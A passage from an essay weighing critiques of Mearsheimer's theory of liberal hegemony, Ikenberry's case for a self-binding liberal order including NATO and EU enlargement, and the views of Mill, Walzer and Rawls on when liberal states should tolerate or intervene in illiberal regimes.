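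In her view, the United States wants to remain dominant and to advance the interests of American capital. She would call this liberal if liberalism means support for capital, citing the austerity that international institutions have imposed on poor countries at the expense of democracy and social welfare. If she is right, the United States cares about a country's form of government only when it gets in the way of these aims. It leaves the Saudi monarchy alone out of indifference or self-interest, neither of which is toleration.

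Mearsheimer objects that Pitts offers little evidence of commercial motives. He also points out that she challenges him on only one of the three main policies he discusses, the Bush Doctrine, by questioning the motives for the Iraq War. He is right that the economic explanation needs more support. Kosovo had almost nothing to offer American investors, and the embargo on Cuba has kept American companies out of a nearby market for decades.

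Pitts also reads too much into a finding that Mearsheimer cites from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs. They found that the United States intervened more than 35 times in developing countries between the Second World War and 2004, and that a stable democracy emerged within ten years only in Colombia. She thinks this record should make us doubt that democracy was ever the goal. But sincere efforts often fail, and Mearsheimer's main complaint about liberal hegemony is that it fails even when leaders are sincere.

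Her point about friendly autocrats is much stronger, and Mearsheimer does not answer it or mention Saudi Arabia in his reply. He insists that American policy towards China, the Middle East and Eastern Europe had liberal motives, but that could be true even if Washington was content to leave the Saudi monarchy in place. It would then be wrong to say that the United States tried to turn as many countries as possible into liberal democracies.

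Raphael Cohen, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, makes a similar objection without the economic argument. In a discussion of Mearsheimer's critics (Saunders, Cohen and colleagues 2021, *Forum 26*), he notes that even the Bush administration counted Egypt and Singapore as close friends. He adds that a liberal foreign policy meant enlarging NATO under Clinton, regime change under Bush and multilateral institutions under Obama. If "liberalism" can refer to all of these policies, the term is hard to use as an explanation for any of them.

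Mearsheimer ends his reply to Pitts by noting that she wants every state to be a stable democracy, which to him "sounds a lot like liberal hegemony". This comparison is unfair, because Pitts also says that respect for other nations' autonomy would often mean restraint, and she proposes that the United States stop selling arms to dictators and rein in the CIA's paramilitary operations.

### The temptation of surplus power

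Waltz founded structural realism, which explains international politics mainly by how power is distributed among states. In 2000, before the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, he argued that states with surplus power are tempted to use it. In his view, a dangerous rival makes a government choose its commitments carefully and keep to them, and without one, foreign policy follows domestic politics and passing moods. He claimed that the United States failed to act over Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole began to make it an issue in the coming presidential election, and that it then acted to keep its leading position in Europe. Waltz therefore expects a dominant state to act erratically. The patchy record of the 1990s fits this view better than Mearsheimer's expectation that such a state will pursue a grand design.

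Waltz did not think good intentions would make unchecked power safe. America's founders would not trust any government without checks and balances, and he asked why unbalanced power should be less dangerous between states than within them. In Central America, where nobody could balance the United States, he found little sign that it had restrained itself over the previous century.

Waltz thought that political beliefs matter as well as power. He wrote that the urge to intervene is strongest when democracy is on the rise and a single democratic state dominates, because citizens of democracies tend to regard undemocratic states as bad whatever they do. This is close to Mearsheimer's view, but Waltz considered unbalanced power dangerous whoever holds it, so he would not expect a dominant state without a universal creed to leave others alone.

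Donald Trump's first presidency may not be a clear test of these views. The National Interest's *John Mearsheimer on International Relations, Great Power Politics* describes Trump's strategy as "illiberal hegemony". If that is accurate, the United States kept seeking dominance after losing interest in spreading liberalism, as Pitts and Waltz would expect. Mearsheimer can reply that unipolarity was ending by then, so his theory no longer applied.

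### If the Soviet Union had won

Wohlforth asks readers to imagine that the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. NATO has dissolved. Communist parties have taken power in countries that used to be American allies, and their governments are hurrying to join the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. The United States has lost a couple of its states and is in such a deep crisis that many of its elites wonder whether Soviet institutions might be better. Wohlforth thinks Soviet leaders in this position would probably have started to intervene abroad, and perhaps gone too far.

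The example changes the sole power's creed but still gives it no rivals. Mearsheimer concedes the point about communism. But the example cannot show that power is enough without a universal creed, because it replaces one universal creed with another. To test that, Wohlforth would need an example of a sole power that did not care how other countries governed themselves. He thinks theocracy, fascism and even nationalism can also lead states to impose their institutions.

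In Wohlforth's story, people in nearly every region want Soviet-style institutions and look to Moscow for help, much as many Eastern Europeans looked to the West after 1989. Neither power nor creed explains this demand. Some of what looks like crusading may therefore begin with requests from abroad. A dominant state that admits eager applicants to its alliance is not being intolerant of them, though it may do more for one side in a divided country than the other side can accept.

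### What Mearsheimer left out

Wohlforth also criticises Mearsheimer's method. Mearsheimer examined only one ideology (liberalism), one distribution of power (unipolarity), and cases in which the United States intervened. Wohlforth thinks this selection makes it hard to tell whether liberalism caused the interventions.

Wohlforth's objection about ideology relies on John Owen's finding that states of all kinds have imposed their institutions on others. He also suggests that the world may have been lucky that its sole great power was liberal, because another might have been more reckless. Mearsheimer replies that he had no room to study every ideology, and that neither nationalism nor realism by itself leads states to rebuild foreign societies. This does not answer the objection, especially given his concession about communism. But Wohlforth has not shown that the alternatives would have been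 worse.

Owen found that states impose institutions most often during struggles between great powers, when they are least secure. Mearsheimer answers that those cases all come from worlds with several great powers, where realism applies, so we can learn little from them about a secure sole power. This is a good defence of his claim that unchecked liberal states crusade, since that claim could be true even if frightened states also impose governments. But it does not support his other claim, that a liberal state cannot pursue liberal hegemony while it has rivals. It also forces him to attribute similar acts to different motives. He has to say that the United States was mainly competing with Moscow when it built a democracy in West Germany, but was following its creed when it tried to build one in Iraq. He could justify this distinction only with evidence about what officials were thinking.

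Wohlforth's most damaging objection is that Mearsheimer leaves out the many countries where the United States could have intervened but chose not to. Wohlforth says that human rights and democracy are often very poor predictors of where it did intervene, and he suspects that ordinary calculations of cost and benefit would do better. Mearsheimer does not respond to this objection or examine in his book why the United States left those countries alone.

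Wohlforth was also surprised that such a prominent realist had explained thirty years of American policy without using realism. He asked why a sole great power would not expand and lock in its gains while it could. Mearsheimer gave two main answers. The first was that officials at the time thought like liberals and often openly disdained realism, which is relevant evidence if the documents support it. The second was that expansion would not work, which is a reason not to try it but does not show that leaders in the 1990s knew it would fail, or that realist motives could not have misled them.

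Robert Jervis, who introduced the collection, later published his own critique of Mearsheimer. As Saunders and colleagues report, he argued that the United States may simply have expanded, as great powers do, because it never felt secure. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, replied that Jervis was too quick to dismiss liberal motives, and that scholars need not replace one sole cause with another. Wilson's view fits the evidence best. Dominance explains why American governments could interfere so widely, and oil helps to explain why they spared the Saudi monarchy, but neither explains why an occupying army would bother to hold elections.

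The table shows what each writer would expect of a dominant state. Layne and Pitts write mainly about the United States, so their entries in the last column are inferences from what they say about that country and its rivals.

| Writer | A liberal dominant state | A non-liberal dominant state |
|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer | Tries to make other countries liberal once it has no rivals | Tries to convert others if its creed is universal, and otherwise leaves their domestic politics alone |
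| Layne | Crusades as soon as it is strong enough, even if it has rivals | Seeks its own sphere of influence and can accept those of others |
| Desch | Crusades where it is dominant, mostly against weak states | Often resists the temptation to seek hegemony |
| Pitts | Supports friendly autocrats and puts its dominance and its companies first | Does much the same, with less talk of democracy |
| Waltz | Takes on too much and intervenes erratically, often in the name of democracy | Also abuses its power, in the name of some other cause |
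| Wohlforth | Imposes its institutions where this seems worth the cost | Does the same, perhaps more recklessly |

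## The case for the liberal order after 1991

Mearsheimer, Waltz and Wohlforth disagree about why a dominant state interferes in other countries, but all three treat its power as unchecked. In *After Victory*, the Princeton political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) argues that a dominant state can put checks on itself and has selfish reasons to do so. If he is right, other countries need not rely on the dominant state's good character or wait for a rival to appear, because it will have accepted rules that protect them.

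### How a dominant state could bind itself

Ikenberry starts from the end of a great war, when the winner has suddenly gained power over the other states. It can dominate them, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that they accept. Domination takes a lot of effort, because the winner has to prevail in every dispute separately, and its lead will probably shrink one day. A far-sighted winner therefore offers to give up some of what it could take now if the other states agree to rules that will still favour it when it is weaker.

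Weaker states have reason to distrust this offer. If they tie themselves to a much stronger state, it may come to control them, or it may lose interest and leave them undefended. If they expect it to decline, they might also get better terms by waiting. Institutions are supposed to calm the fears of control and abandonment. An alliance with permanent headquarters and regular meetings is awkward to leave, and common rules make it harder for the strong state to demand whatever it likes. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, which limits the "returns to power". A party that loses an election in a constitutional democracy keeps its property and its right to stand again, so it has no need to take up arms.

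Other states have little reason to trust a promise from a state strong enough to break it, unless something makes the promise credible. In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) argues that democracy makes American promises credible. The United States makes policy slowly and in public, so allies can see changes coming and lobby against them. He calls these chances to be heard "voice opportunities". Autocrats find it harder to reassure other states. He thinks a proposed security guarantee among the European powers after the Napoleonic wars failed mainly because most of them could not make binding commitments, and that the eccentric personal diplomacy of Tsar Alexander of Russia was the most obvious example.

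The United States came closest to Ikenberry's model between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods institutions for the world economy and an alliance with Japan. In the 2005 article, he describes two bargains behind this order. In one, the United States protected its allies and opened its markets to them, and they supported it against the Soviet Union. In the other, they accepted American leadership, and the United States agreed to consult them and follow the rules. The second bargain matters more for the period after 1991 because it addressed the allies' fear of American power.

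Ikenberry's main evidence is that by 2000 NATO had survived and hardly any states were balancing against the United States. Realists, including Mearsheimer and Layne, had expected the Western alliances to loosen after the Cold War or other powers to start balancing. Ikenberry adds that Soviet leaders had accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made them less afraid that the West would exploit their weakness. But Wohlforth explained the lack of balancing more simply, arguing that the United States was too strong for it to work. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted its central idea of "binding institutions". The contentment of allies is also weak evidence of how the United States would treat countries outside its alliances.

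A comparison in the 2005 article creates more trouble for the theory. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry argued that a larger lead makes an institutional bargain easier, because the leading state can give up more and weaker states are keener to be reassured. In the 2005 article, he explained why the United States had accepted multilateral rules in Europe but dealt with its Asian allies one at a time. It was dominant in Asia and wanted less from its partners there, so it had little reason to give up its freedom of action. A larger lead therefore also makes self-restraint less necessary. Ikenberry saw the same temptation on a global scale under unipolarity, and noted that the Bush administration was seeking separate deals with dozens of countries to get around the International Criminal Court.

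Ikenberry still expected the United States to choose rules in the end. He argued that an interdependent economy needs coordination, that the American political tradition favours the rule of law, and that good institutions would protect American interests once China and India had caught up. This last reason applies only to a state that expects to decline, because a state that expected to stay ahead forever would not need that protection.

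### Liberal order without crusading

A state can bind itself to its allies and still crusade against other regimes, so Ikenberry also has to show that building a liberal order is different from making other countries liberal. *Liberal Leviathan* (Ikenberry 2011) defines a liberal international order as open and at least loosely based on rules, in contrast to a world of rival blocs or exclusive spheres of influence. The definition therefore concerns how states deal with one another and leaves open how they govern themselves. Ikenberry treats George W. Bush's foreign policy as an attempt to break out of this order, whereas Mearsheimer sees Bush as following the same liberal logic as Clinton.

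The title of Ikenberry's *A World Safe for Democracy* (2020) echoes the speech in which Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany. According to a notice in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the book defends liberal internationalism as the most viable path to such a world. Democracies can survive in a world that also contains other kinds of regime, so the phrase is less ambitious than it sounds. But Wilson also wanted a democratic Germany. Protecting democracy comes to require changing other regimes once a government decides that its own democracy cannot be safe while certain dictatorships exist.

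In *Liberal World* (2018), Ikenberry and Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, observed that most institutions of the liberal order do not require their members to be democracies. Members only have to accept the status quo and keep their commitments. The Soviet Union worked with the United States through the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox, and China, Iran and Russia signed the Paris climate agreement. These examples show that liberal states can cooperate with regimes they dislike. They are weaker evidence of toleration, because the United States could want to eradicate smallpox without tolerating communism on principle.

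One awkward consequence of Ikenberry's theory is that, if democracies make more reliable promises, a leading state that wants dependable partners has a reason to want them to be democratic. He does not conclude that it should make them democratic by force. But he conceded in 2005 that unipolar power becomes "more expansive" when it is connected to liberal ideals, and Mearsheimer would probably agree.

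### The argument with the restrainers

Advocates of restraint want the United States to intervene less and reduce its commitments abroad. Deudney and Ikenberry attacked them in a 2021 article, *Misplaced Restraint*. According to *The Plight of the Foreign Policy Realists*, a hostile reply in The National Interest, they described a coalition of libertarians, realists and the anti-imperialist left "haunted by the Iraq war", which Deudney and Ikenberry blame on realist thinking. They argued that the restrainers misunderstand why the United States succeeded in the twentieth century, and that restraint would harm the prospects for democracy and human rights around the world. Stieb (2026), in *The Left Needs to Get Serious About World Order*, calls the progressive restrainers' proposal "fundamentally incoherent".

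Deudney and Ikenberry are right that one can oppose the invasion of Iraq and still want the United States to defend Norway. But their opponents can reply that the same officials and alliances both defend allies and intervene abroad. The National Interest cites Tony Blair's speech in Chicago during the Kosovo war and the liberal officials who persuaded Obama to intervene in Libya. Libya is an especially hard case for Ikenberry because the Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians. The United States was therefore working through institutions, rather than breaking out of them, when it helped to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

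Deudney and Ikenberry also defend democracy promotion. In *Democratic Internationalism*, they give American leadership much of the credit for the fact that most countries had become democracies, and they urge the United States to begin a new phase of promoting democracy. Their reason, given in *Liberal World*, is that more liberal democracies would mean more peace, prosperity and respect for human rights. Jack Snyder gives some support to the claim about prosperity in the collection by Jervis and colleagues. He writes that no country except Singapore and some oil states has exceeded about a quarter of the American level of income without becoming a full democracy.

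However, countries may become democratic because they are getting rich, and the benefits of democracy do not prove that outsiders can create it. But if those benefits are large, aid and election monitoring are worthwhile even if they succeed only occasionally, because little is lost when they fail. This is the best argument for democracy promotion, but it does not support spreading democracy by force, because much more is lost when an invasion fails.

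### The enlargement of NATO and the European Union

The defenders' best example is the eastward enlargement of NATO and the European Union. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. Seven more countries, including the three Baltic states, followed in 2004, the same year that eight formerly communist countries joined the European Union. These countries' governments applied to join rather than being forced to by invasion, and they spent years changing their laws to qualify. Their voters approved EU membership in referendums. In *Zero-Sum Nation*, Traub quotes Ikenberry's remark that more countries "wanted in than wanted out" of the American-led order, and adds that the United States had only one vote in NATO even though it dominated the alliance.

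Mearsheimer counts the same enlargement as liberal hegemony. In his reply in the collection by Jervis and colleagues, he groups it with Western support for the "colour revolutions", the protest movements that followed disputed elections in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. In his view, Western leaders were trying to remake the region along liberal lines and continued despite Russia's objections. The applicants' enthusiasm does not refute this, because a state can try to remake a region whose governments welcome the change.

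The conditions for joining the European Union and NATO partly support Mearsheimer. In 1993 the European Union decided that new members from the east would need stable democratic institutions, the rule of law, protection for minorities and a working market economy. NATO also expected its new members to be democracies, although Portugal was a dictatorship when it became a founding member in 1949. The alliance became more demanding about its members' regimes after the Soviet threat had gone, as his theory predicts.

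Setting conditions for membership is not coercion as most international lawyers use the word. No state has a right to join the European Union, any more than to receive aid, and Norway and Switzerland have prospered outside it. The pressure on poorer countries was greater. In 1997 the EU and NATO both left Slovakia out of their first round of eastern candidates, largely because of the authoritarian methods of its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar. He lost power after an election the following year, in which Slovaks could have kept him and accepted continued exclusion.

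Russia's complaint about NATO enlargement remains even though the applicants consented. According to The National Interest, realists warned that enlargement would make Russia more revanchist, and that more small states would then seek NATO's protection until the burden became too great. They may have been right, but a policy can be dangerous without being intolerant. Poland's entry into NATO did not change how Russia governed itself, whereas a Russian veto would have restricted Poland's use of its independence.

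Mearsheimer's case is stronger on Ukraine. In 2008 NATO announced that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, when polls found that more Ukrainians opposed joining than supported it. Encouraging one side of a divided country is closer to remaking it than admitting an eager applicant is. The Russian government had also watched protesters who had Western sympathy bring new leaders to power in neighbouring countries, and it could reasonably wonder whether Western governments hoped for the same in Moscow.

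Enlargement is hard to classify as simply liberal or realist, because many Poles and Estonians wanted to join NATO for protection against Russia, which is a realist motive. It also did not always produce lasting liberal governments. The National Interest says that Hungary and Poland "did not turn liberal-democratic". This is unfair to Poland, where voters replaced a nationalist government in 2023, but truer of Hungary under Viktor Orbán. The European Union had much more influence over applicants than over members, since its treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member.

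### Snyder's return to Cold War liberalism

Snyder agrees with much of what Mearsheimer says about liberal excess in the 1990s, but he thinks the remedy is an older kind of liberalism. In his review in the collection by Jervis and colleagues, he praises the Western order of the Cold War for being liberal without being dogmatic. Under what scholars call embedded liberalism, governments combined open trade with welfare states and management of the economy, which gave workers hurt by foreign competition some protection and less reason to turn to nationalists. The order also made allowances for British and French nationalism and for American privileges. The United States supported dictators when it suited and paid little attention to human rights abroad. Now that China and to some degree Russia are rivals again, Snyder expects the pressure to be prudent to return, and he wants the United States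 to stop exporting democracy to "infertile soil".

Mearsheimer gives four answers:

1. The Western order was realist at its core, because the United States built it to compete with the Soviet Union. Its liberal features served that purpose.
2. The order depended on the Soviet threat, so it is unclear how the United States could have continued the same policy after the threat disappeared.
3. Snyder does not explain why American leaders went so wrong in the 1990s, so he cannot be confident that liberals would avoid the same mistake again.
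4. An order built to contain China would also be realist. If unipolarity returned instead, a modest liberal policy would probably not stay modest.

The first answer is partly a matter of definition. Mearsheimer finds it hard to see how an order could be both liberal and realist, but the United States could want West Germany to be both safe from the Soviet army and a democracy. Ikenberry thinks American policy after 1945 succeeded because it combined the two outlooks. He illustrates them with President Harry Truman, who carried a poem about universal peace in his wallet, and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, who was famously sceptical of the United Nations. Mearsheimer's third answer is unfair, because Snyder does offer an explanation. He says unipolarity allowed liberals to indulge themselves, and Mearsheimer believes the same.

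The point about the Soviet threat is much harder to answer. If fear of a rival made Cold War liberals prudent, their example shows only that liberal states can leave dictatorships alone while they have rivals, which Mearsheimer never denied. American governments also backed the coups in Guatemala and Chile, so Cold War liberalism was not especially tolerant. A return to it might reduce attempts to build democracies without reducing the number of coups.

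### Whether self-binding has held

Ikenberry's theory works only if institutions stop the United States from doing some things it wants to do. He acknowledged from the start that after 1945 the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible. In the 2005 article, he called the actual restraints on American policy in Europe "minimal".

Bush's presidency forced Ikenberry to separate a strong version of his claim from a weak one, as he does in the preface to *Liberal Leviathan*. The strong version was that the United States had bound itself so thoroughly that it could not break free, and he admits that Bush tried to break free. The weak version was that a president could try but would not want to, and would be punished for trying. Ikenberry thinks Bush may well have been punished, and notes that he retreated from his policies in his last years in office.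 There is some evidence of this punishment in Iraq. NATO as an alliance had not joined the war, so Washington had no ready pool of allied reinforcements and had to persuade governments one by one to keep their troops there. But a penalty that follows an invasion comes too late to protect the government that was overthrown.

In 2018, Deudney and Ikenberry still thought it unrealistic to expect "a few years of nationalist demagoguery" to undo the liberal order. They expected any real withdrawal to be very difficult because so many companies, civic groups and officials had built their work around its institutions. This was a reasonable forecast for Donald Trump's first term, in which he renegotiated the North American trade agreement and kept the United States in NATO.

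The liberal order has fared worse in Donald Trump's second term than in his first. Chatham House (2025), a British research institute, wrote that the United States had been an ambivalent supporter of the order, always guarding its own sovereignty, and now rejected it outright. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, cites American withdrawals from UN bodies and from climate and human-rights agreements, and the dismantling of the aid agency USAID in 2025. It forecasts a fragmented world of regional orders with weaker universal institutions, rather than a complete collapse.

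Ikenberry has become less optimistic too. In February 2026 he told Maben that the order was now more likely to collapse and that the Trump administration was trying to dismantle it (*John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, 2026). He still considers its institutions "very hard to kill". The United States cannot leave NATO without an act of Congress, though a president can severely weaken the alliance without leaving it. Countries such as Canada and Japan can keep other bodies running in the hope that the United States will return. *The Liberal-International Order Will Survive* (Quillette, 2025) and *Don't Give Up on Global Order*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, also express hope for recovery.

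The order may survive, but an institution can survive without restraining anyone. If the World Health Organization carries on without the United States, it no longer binds the United States to anything. Ikenberry originally claimed that membership would limit what the leading state could do. The claim that the order can outlast that state's departure is easier to defend, but a country that the leading state wants to coerce can take little comfort from it.

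Ikenberry's proposed remedy is mostly domestic. He wants Congress to limit what presidents can do by executive order and to reassert its role in tariffs and security. In *After Victory*, he argued that American democracy made American promises believable, so it makes sense that he would start there. But he also told Maben that polarised societies find it harder to make international commitments. A president who rejoins an institution may have only four or eight years before a successor leaves it again, and foreign governments have now seen Trump return to office once.

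## Where liberal philosophers set the limit of toleration

Mearsheimer and Ikenberry disagree about what a dominant liberal state will do, but neither answer settles what it should do. Crusading could be wrong even if unchecked liberal states almost always crusade. A state that has bound itself to rules could still have a duty to break them when a foreign government is massacring its own people. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill and the Americans Michael Walzer and John Rawls all thought, as Kant did, that liberal states should leave many illiberal governments alone. Their reasons differed, so they disagreed about which governments those were.

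### Mill on winning one's own freedom

Mill asked in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) whether a free country may help another people overthrow its own rulers, and answered "as a general rule, No". He thought starting a war to spread an idea was as criminal as starting one for territory, but he opposed such help mainly because he thought it would not work.

Mill argued that a people keeps its freedom only if it is determined to, because someone will always try to take it away, whether a general, conspirators or the elected government itself. He thought the only good evidence of this determination is that enough people are willing to face danger to overthrow their oppressors. If they are not, a free constitution that foreigners give them will soon collapse or survive in name only. Fighting for freedom also helps create the determination to keep it, because people value what they have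 made sacrifices for.

Mill considered the objection that people who have lived under a despot cannot learn the habits of free citizens until they are free. He said this would be conclusive if intervention really gave them freedom, so his rule depends on the prediction that freedom won for them by outsiders will not last. West Germany and Japan, which stayed democratic after the American occupations, count against that prediction, though most attempts to impose democracy have gone worse. Mill's test is also harsh on people who badly want liberty but lose to a well-armed ruler, because their defeat would show, by that test, that they did not want it enough.

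Mill allowed several exceptions. A free country threatened by a coalition of despots may treat liberals in every country as its allies. If it defeats a despot in a defensive war, it may refuse to make peace until he has gone. This exception would cover the Allied insistence on a new government in Germany in 1945. Neighbouring states may demand a fair compromise in a civil war that neither side can win soon, or in which the winner could hold down the loser only by great cruelty.

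A further exception concerns foreign domination. When a foreign army holds a people down or keeps its tyrant in power, a failed revolt does not show that the people lack the will to be free, so outsiders may restore the balance. In 1849 Russian troops helped Austria crush a Hungarian revolt that had looked likely to succeed. Mill thought England should have warned Russia that it would help the Hungarians if Russia helped Austria, although he admitted that this might not have been safe without France. He wanted a powerful liberal state to enforce non-intervention on others as well as practise it, and predicted that the first country strong and brave enough to forbid such interventions throughout Europe would soon lead an alliance of free peoples.

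Mill applied all of this only to relations among what he called civilised nations. In a passage later reprinted as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he excluded "barbarians" from the rule because, he claimed, they would not follow any rules in return, and foreign rule was still likely to do them good, as he thought Roman rule had done in Gaul and Spain. In his view they had no rights as nations, except to treatment that would prepare them to become nations.

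Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, uses the Indian kingdom of Oudh as his main example of this exclusion in the full text in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*. British troops had protected Oudh's rulers from invasion and revolt, which removed the only checks on how badly they governed. Mill concluded that Britain was responsible for the misrule and that annexing the kingdom in 1856 was a duty it had put off for too long.

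Mill was right that a state that keeps a tyrant in power cannot excuse itself by saying it does not interfere. But on his own account, Britain had created the misrule in Oudh by dominating it, and he used that misrule to justify dominating it completely. A year after the annexation, Oudh became a centre of the great Indian rebellion against the British. In Europe, Mill would have called this a revolt against a foreign yoke. His rule against intervention gives little protection if a powerful state can decide for itself which peoples are civilised enough to benefit from it.

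### Walzer's presumption that a state fits its people

Mill's essay found new readers during the Vietnam War. In *Mill's "A few words on non-intervention"*, Walzer (2007) recalls that almost every American leader repeated the claim that Vietnamese freedom depended on the Vietnamese themselves, but that opponents of the war took the claim most seriously. Walzer built on Mill in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) defended the book against four critics who accused it of protecting tyrants.

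Walzer relies less than Mill on predicting how an intervention will turn out. He asks foreigners to presume that a state and the community it governs "fit" each other, that is, that the government reflects the people's own traditions, even if it is not democratic. He asks this partly because outsiders know too little about a country's history, loyalties and resentments to judge, and partly out of respect for a community whose members have built a common life over generations. Walzer also expects many people to defend their country against invaders whatever they think of its rulers, so an invasion forces them to risk their lives.

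This presumption does not make tyranny acceptable. Walzer separates a government's standing with its own citizens from its standing with foreigners. The citizens of a tyranny always have the right to rebel. They also have the right to decide against it, perhaps because they expect to lose, are loyal to the ruler, or are used to him. A foreign army that overthrows the tyrant takes this decision away from them.

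Walzer illustrates the point with Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in 1978 and won a second in 1979. Between the two campaigns, they had to bargain with other opponents of the government and commit to a certain kind of regime. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, they would not have needed these allies, and the foreigners and whichever rebels they preferred would have shaped the new regime.

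The presumption fails in three kinds of case. Outsiders may help a nation that is fighting to break away from a larger state, because the government there plainly does not fit the community. They may intervene in a civil war to offset another foreign power's intervention. They may also use force against a government that massacres or enslaves its people. In 1980 Walzer added mass expulsion to these grounds for force, citing the millions of refugees who had fled what is now Bangladesh. Anything less is "ordinary" oppression and does not justify war, though he does not rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure.

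These exceptions can be read broadly. Walzer accepted that apartheid South Africa might fall under two of them, since black activists described their people as virtual slaves and the government itself treated them as a separate nation. Doyle (2009) concludes in *A Few Words On Mill, Walzer, And Nonintervention* that the case for intervention should go beyond Walzer's exceptions. The philosopher Jeff McMahan likewise argues that respect for self-determination does not require a rule against intervention as strict as Walzer's.

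An obvious weakness of the presumption is that a government may seem to fit its people only because it frightens them. In *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban replied to Walzer that the unified nation-state is a myth that hides class conflict and repression. He would let outsiders breach a state's sovereignty to protect basic rights to security and subsistence. Walzer had argued that soldiers and police come from the same families and villages as everyone else, so they will not fight for long unless the regime has some support. But a ruler can recruit them from one favoured minority and pay them with oil money, and the support of a tenth of the population may then be enough to hold down the rest.

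Beitz (2009), in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, finds Walzer's idea of fit ambiguous. Walzer treats fit sometimes as something foreigners must presume, sometimes as the standard for a legitimate government, and sometimes as a fact about illegitimate governments. Nearly every home-grown tyranny has fit if the term means only that a regime grew out of local history, but many tyrannies lack it if it means that the government represents its people, and foreigners may sometimes know this.

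Walzer's best answer to his critics is an invented case in which intervention would require no fighting. Algeria has become a brutal religious dictatorship with deep roots in local culture. Sweden could put a chemical in the water supply that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats, and they would feel no sense of loss. Walzer is certain that Sweden should not use it, because the Algerians' religion and politics have value for them that Swedish opinions cannot override.

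Most readers will agree with Walzer that Sweden should not use the chemical, but perhaps for a different reason. The chemical would rewrite people's minds without their consent, which would be wrong even if Sweden did it to a single Algerian living alone. In a fairer test, Sweden would harmlessly remove the dictators and leave everyone's mind unchanged, so that Algerians could hold an election. Walzer would presumably still object, but far fewer readers would share his certainty.

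### Rawls's law for liberal and decent peoples

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, asked what foreign policy a just liberal society should have, and in particular how far it should tolerate nonliberal societies. Toleration, as he defines it, requires a liberal people to refrain from using military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make a society change its ways, and to recognise that society as an equal member in good standing of what he calls the Society of Peoples. He writes of peoples rather than states because peoples, in his sense, limit their own interests out of respect for others, which states as usually understood do not.

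Rawls derives his principles from a thought experiment called the original position. In its domestic form, introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), citizens' representatives choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know the wealth, talents or religion of the people they represent, so they cannot favour the rich or the largest church. Rawls thinks they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone.

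Rawls then repeats the experiment for international relations. This time the parties represent liberal peoples, and they do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its natural resources or its relative strength. A government that knows its power is unchecked may see little reason to accept a ban on intervention, but a representative who does not know their people's strength will want one in case that people is small and weak. In Rawls's theory, the duty of restraint therefore does not depend on a balance of power.

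The parties do not choose from a menu of theories, as they do in the domestic version. They only consider how to interpret eight principles that Rawls takes from the history of international law:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. They must keep their treaties.
3. They are equal, and are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They must not intervene in one another's affairs.
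5. They may go to war in self-defence but not for other reasons.
6. They must honour human rights.
7. They must observe limits on how they fight.
8. They must help peoples whose poverty or other misfortunes prevent them from having a just or decent government.

Rawls allows exceptions to the fourth and fifth principles in cases of grave human rights violations. He then argues that representatives of decent peoples, placed behind the same kind of veil of ignorance, would accept the same principles.

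A decent people must meet two criteria. First, it must have no aggressive aims and must pursue its ends peacefully. Second, its legal system must secure human rights for everyone, impose duties that people can recognise as moral ones, and have judges who sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves a common idea of justice. A decent people need not give everyone an equal vote, or any vote, but it must have a procedure of consultation in which every person belongs to a group and the rulers listen to a body that represents each group. Officials owe dissenters a serious answer, and dissenters may protest again if the answer does not satisfy them.

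Rawls illustrates this with Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. Only Muslims may hold the highest political and judicial offices, but people of other religions worship without fear and can rise to high command in the army. The rulers have not sought an empire, partly because their theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual duty rather than a military one. Dissent has led to important reforms in the rights of women. Rawls does not think Kazanistan is perfectly just, but he writes that something like it is the best we can realistically hope for. *From Utopia to Kazanistan* (Tasioulas 2002) rejects that view as a counsel of despair.

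A decent people must honour a short list of human rights: the right to life, including the means of subsistence; freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought; personal property; and similar treatment of similar cases. Rawls says that Articles 3 to 18 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights can roughly count as human rights in his sense. That range excludes Articles 19 to 21, which cover free expression, free assembly and elections.

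Rawls keeps the list short because he uses it to limit forceful intervention, in which he includes diplomatic and economic sanctions. A society that honours these rights is immune from such intervention, so every right he added would be a new reason for coercing foreign societies.

An outlaw state, by contrast, goes to war for its own advantage or violates these rights. Rawls gives two reasons for not tolerating such states. First, they are dangerous, so everyone is safer if they change. Second, a society that runs on slavery or terror is not a system of cooperation, so it lacks what makes a decent society worth respecting. Only the second reason applies when the state is weak and harmless to other peoples. Rawls imagines a society like the Aztecs that threatens no law-abiding people but keeps its lowest class as slaves and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He thinks other peoples should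 try persuasion and then sanctions, and he accepts military intervention if the abuses are egregious and sanctions fail.

### Tolerating abroad what liberals condemn at home

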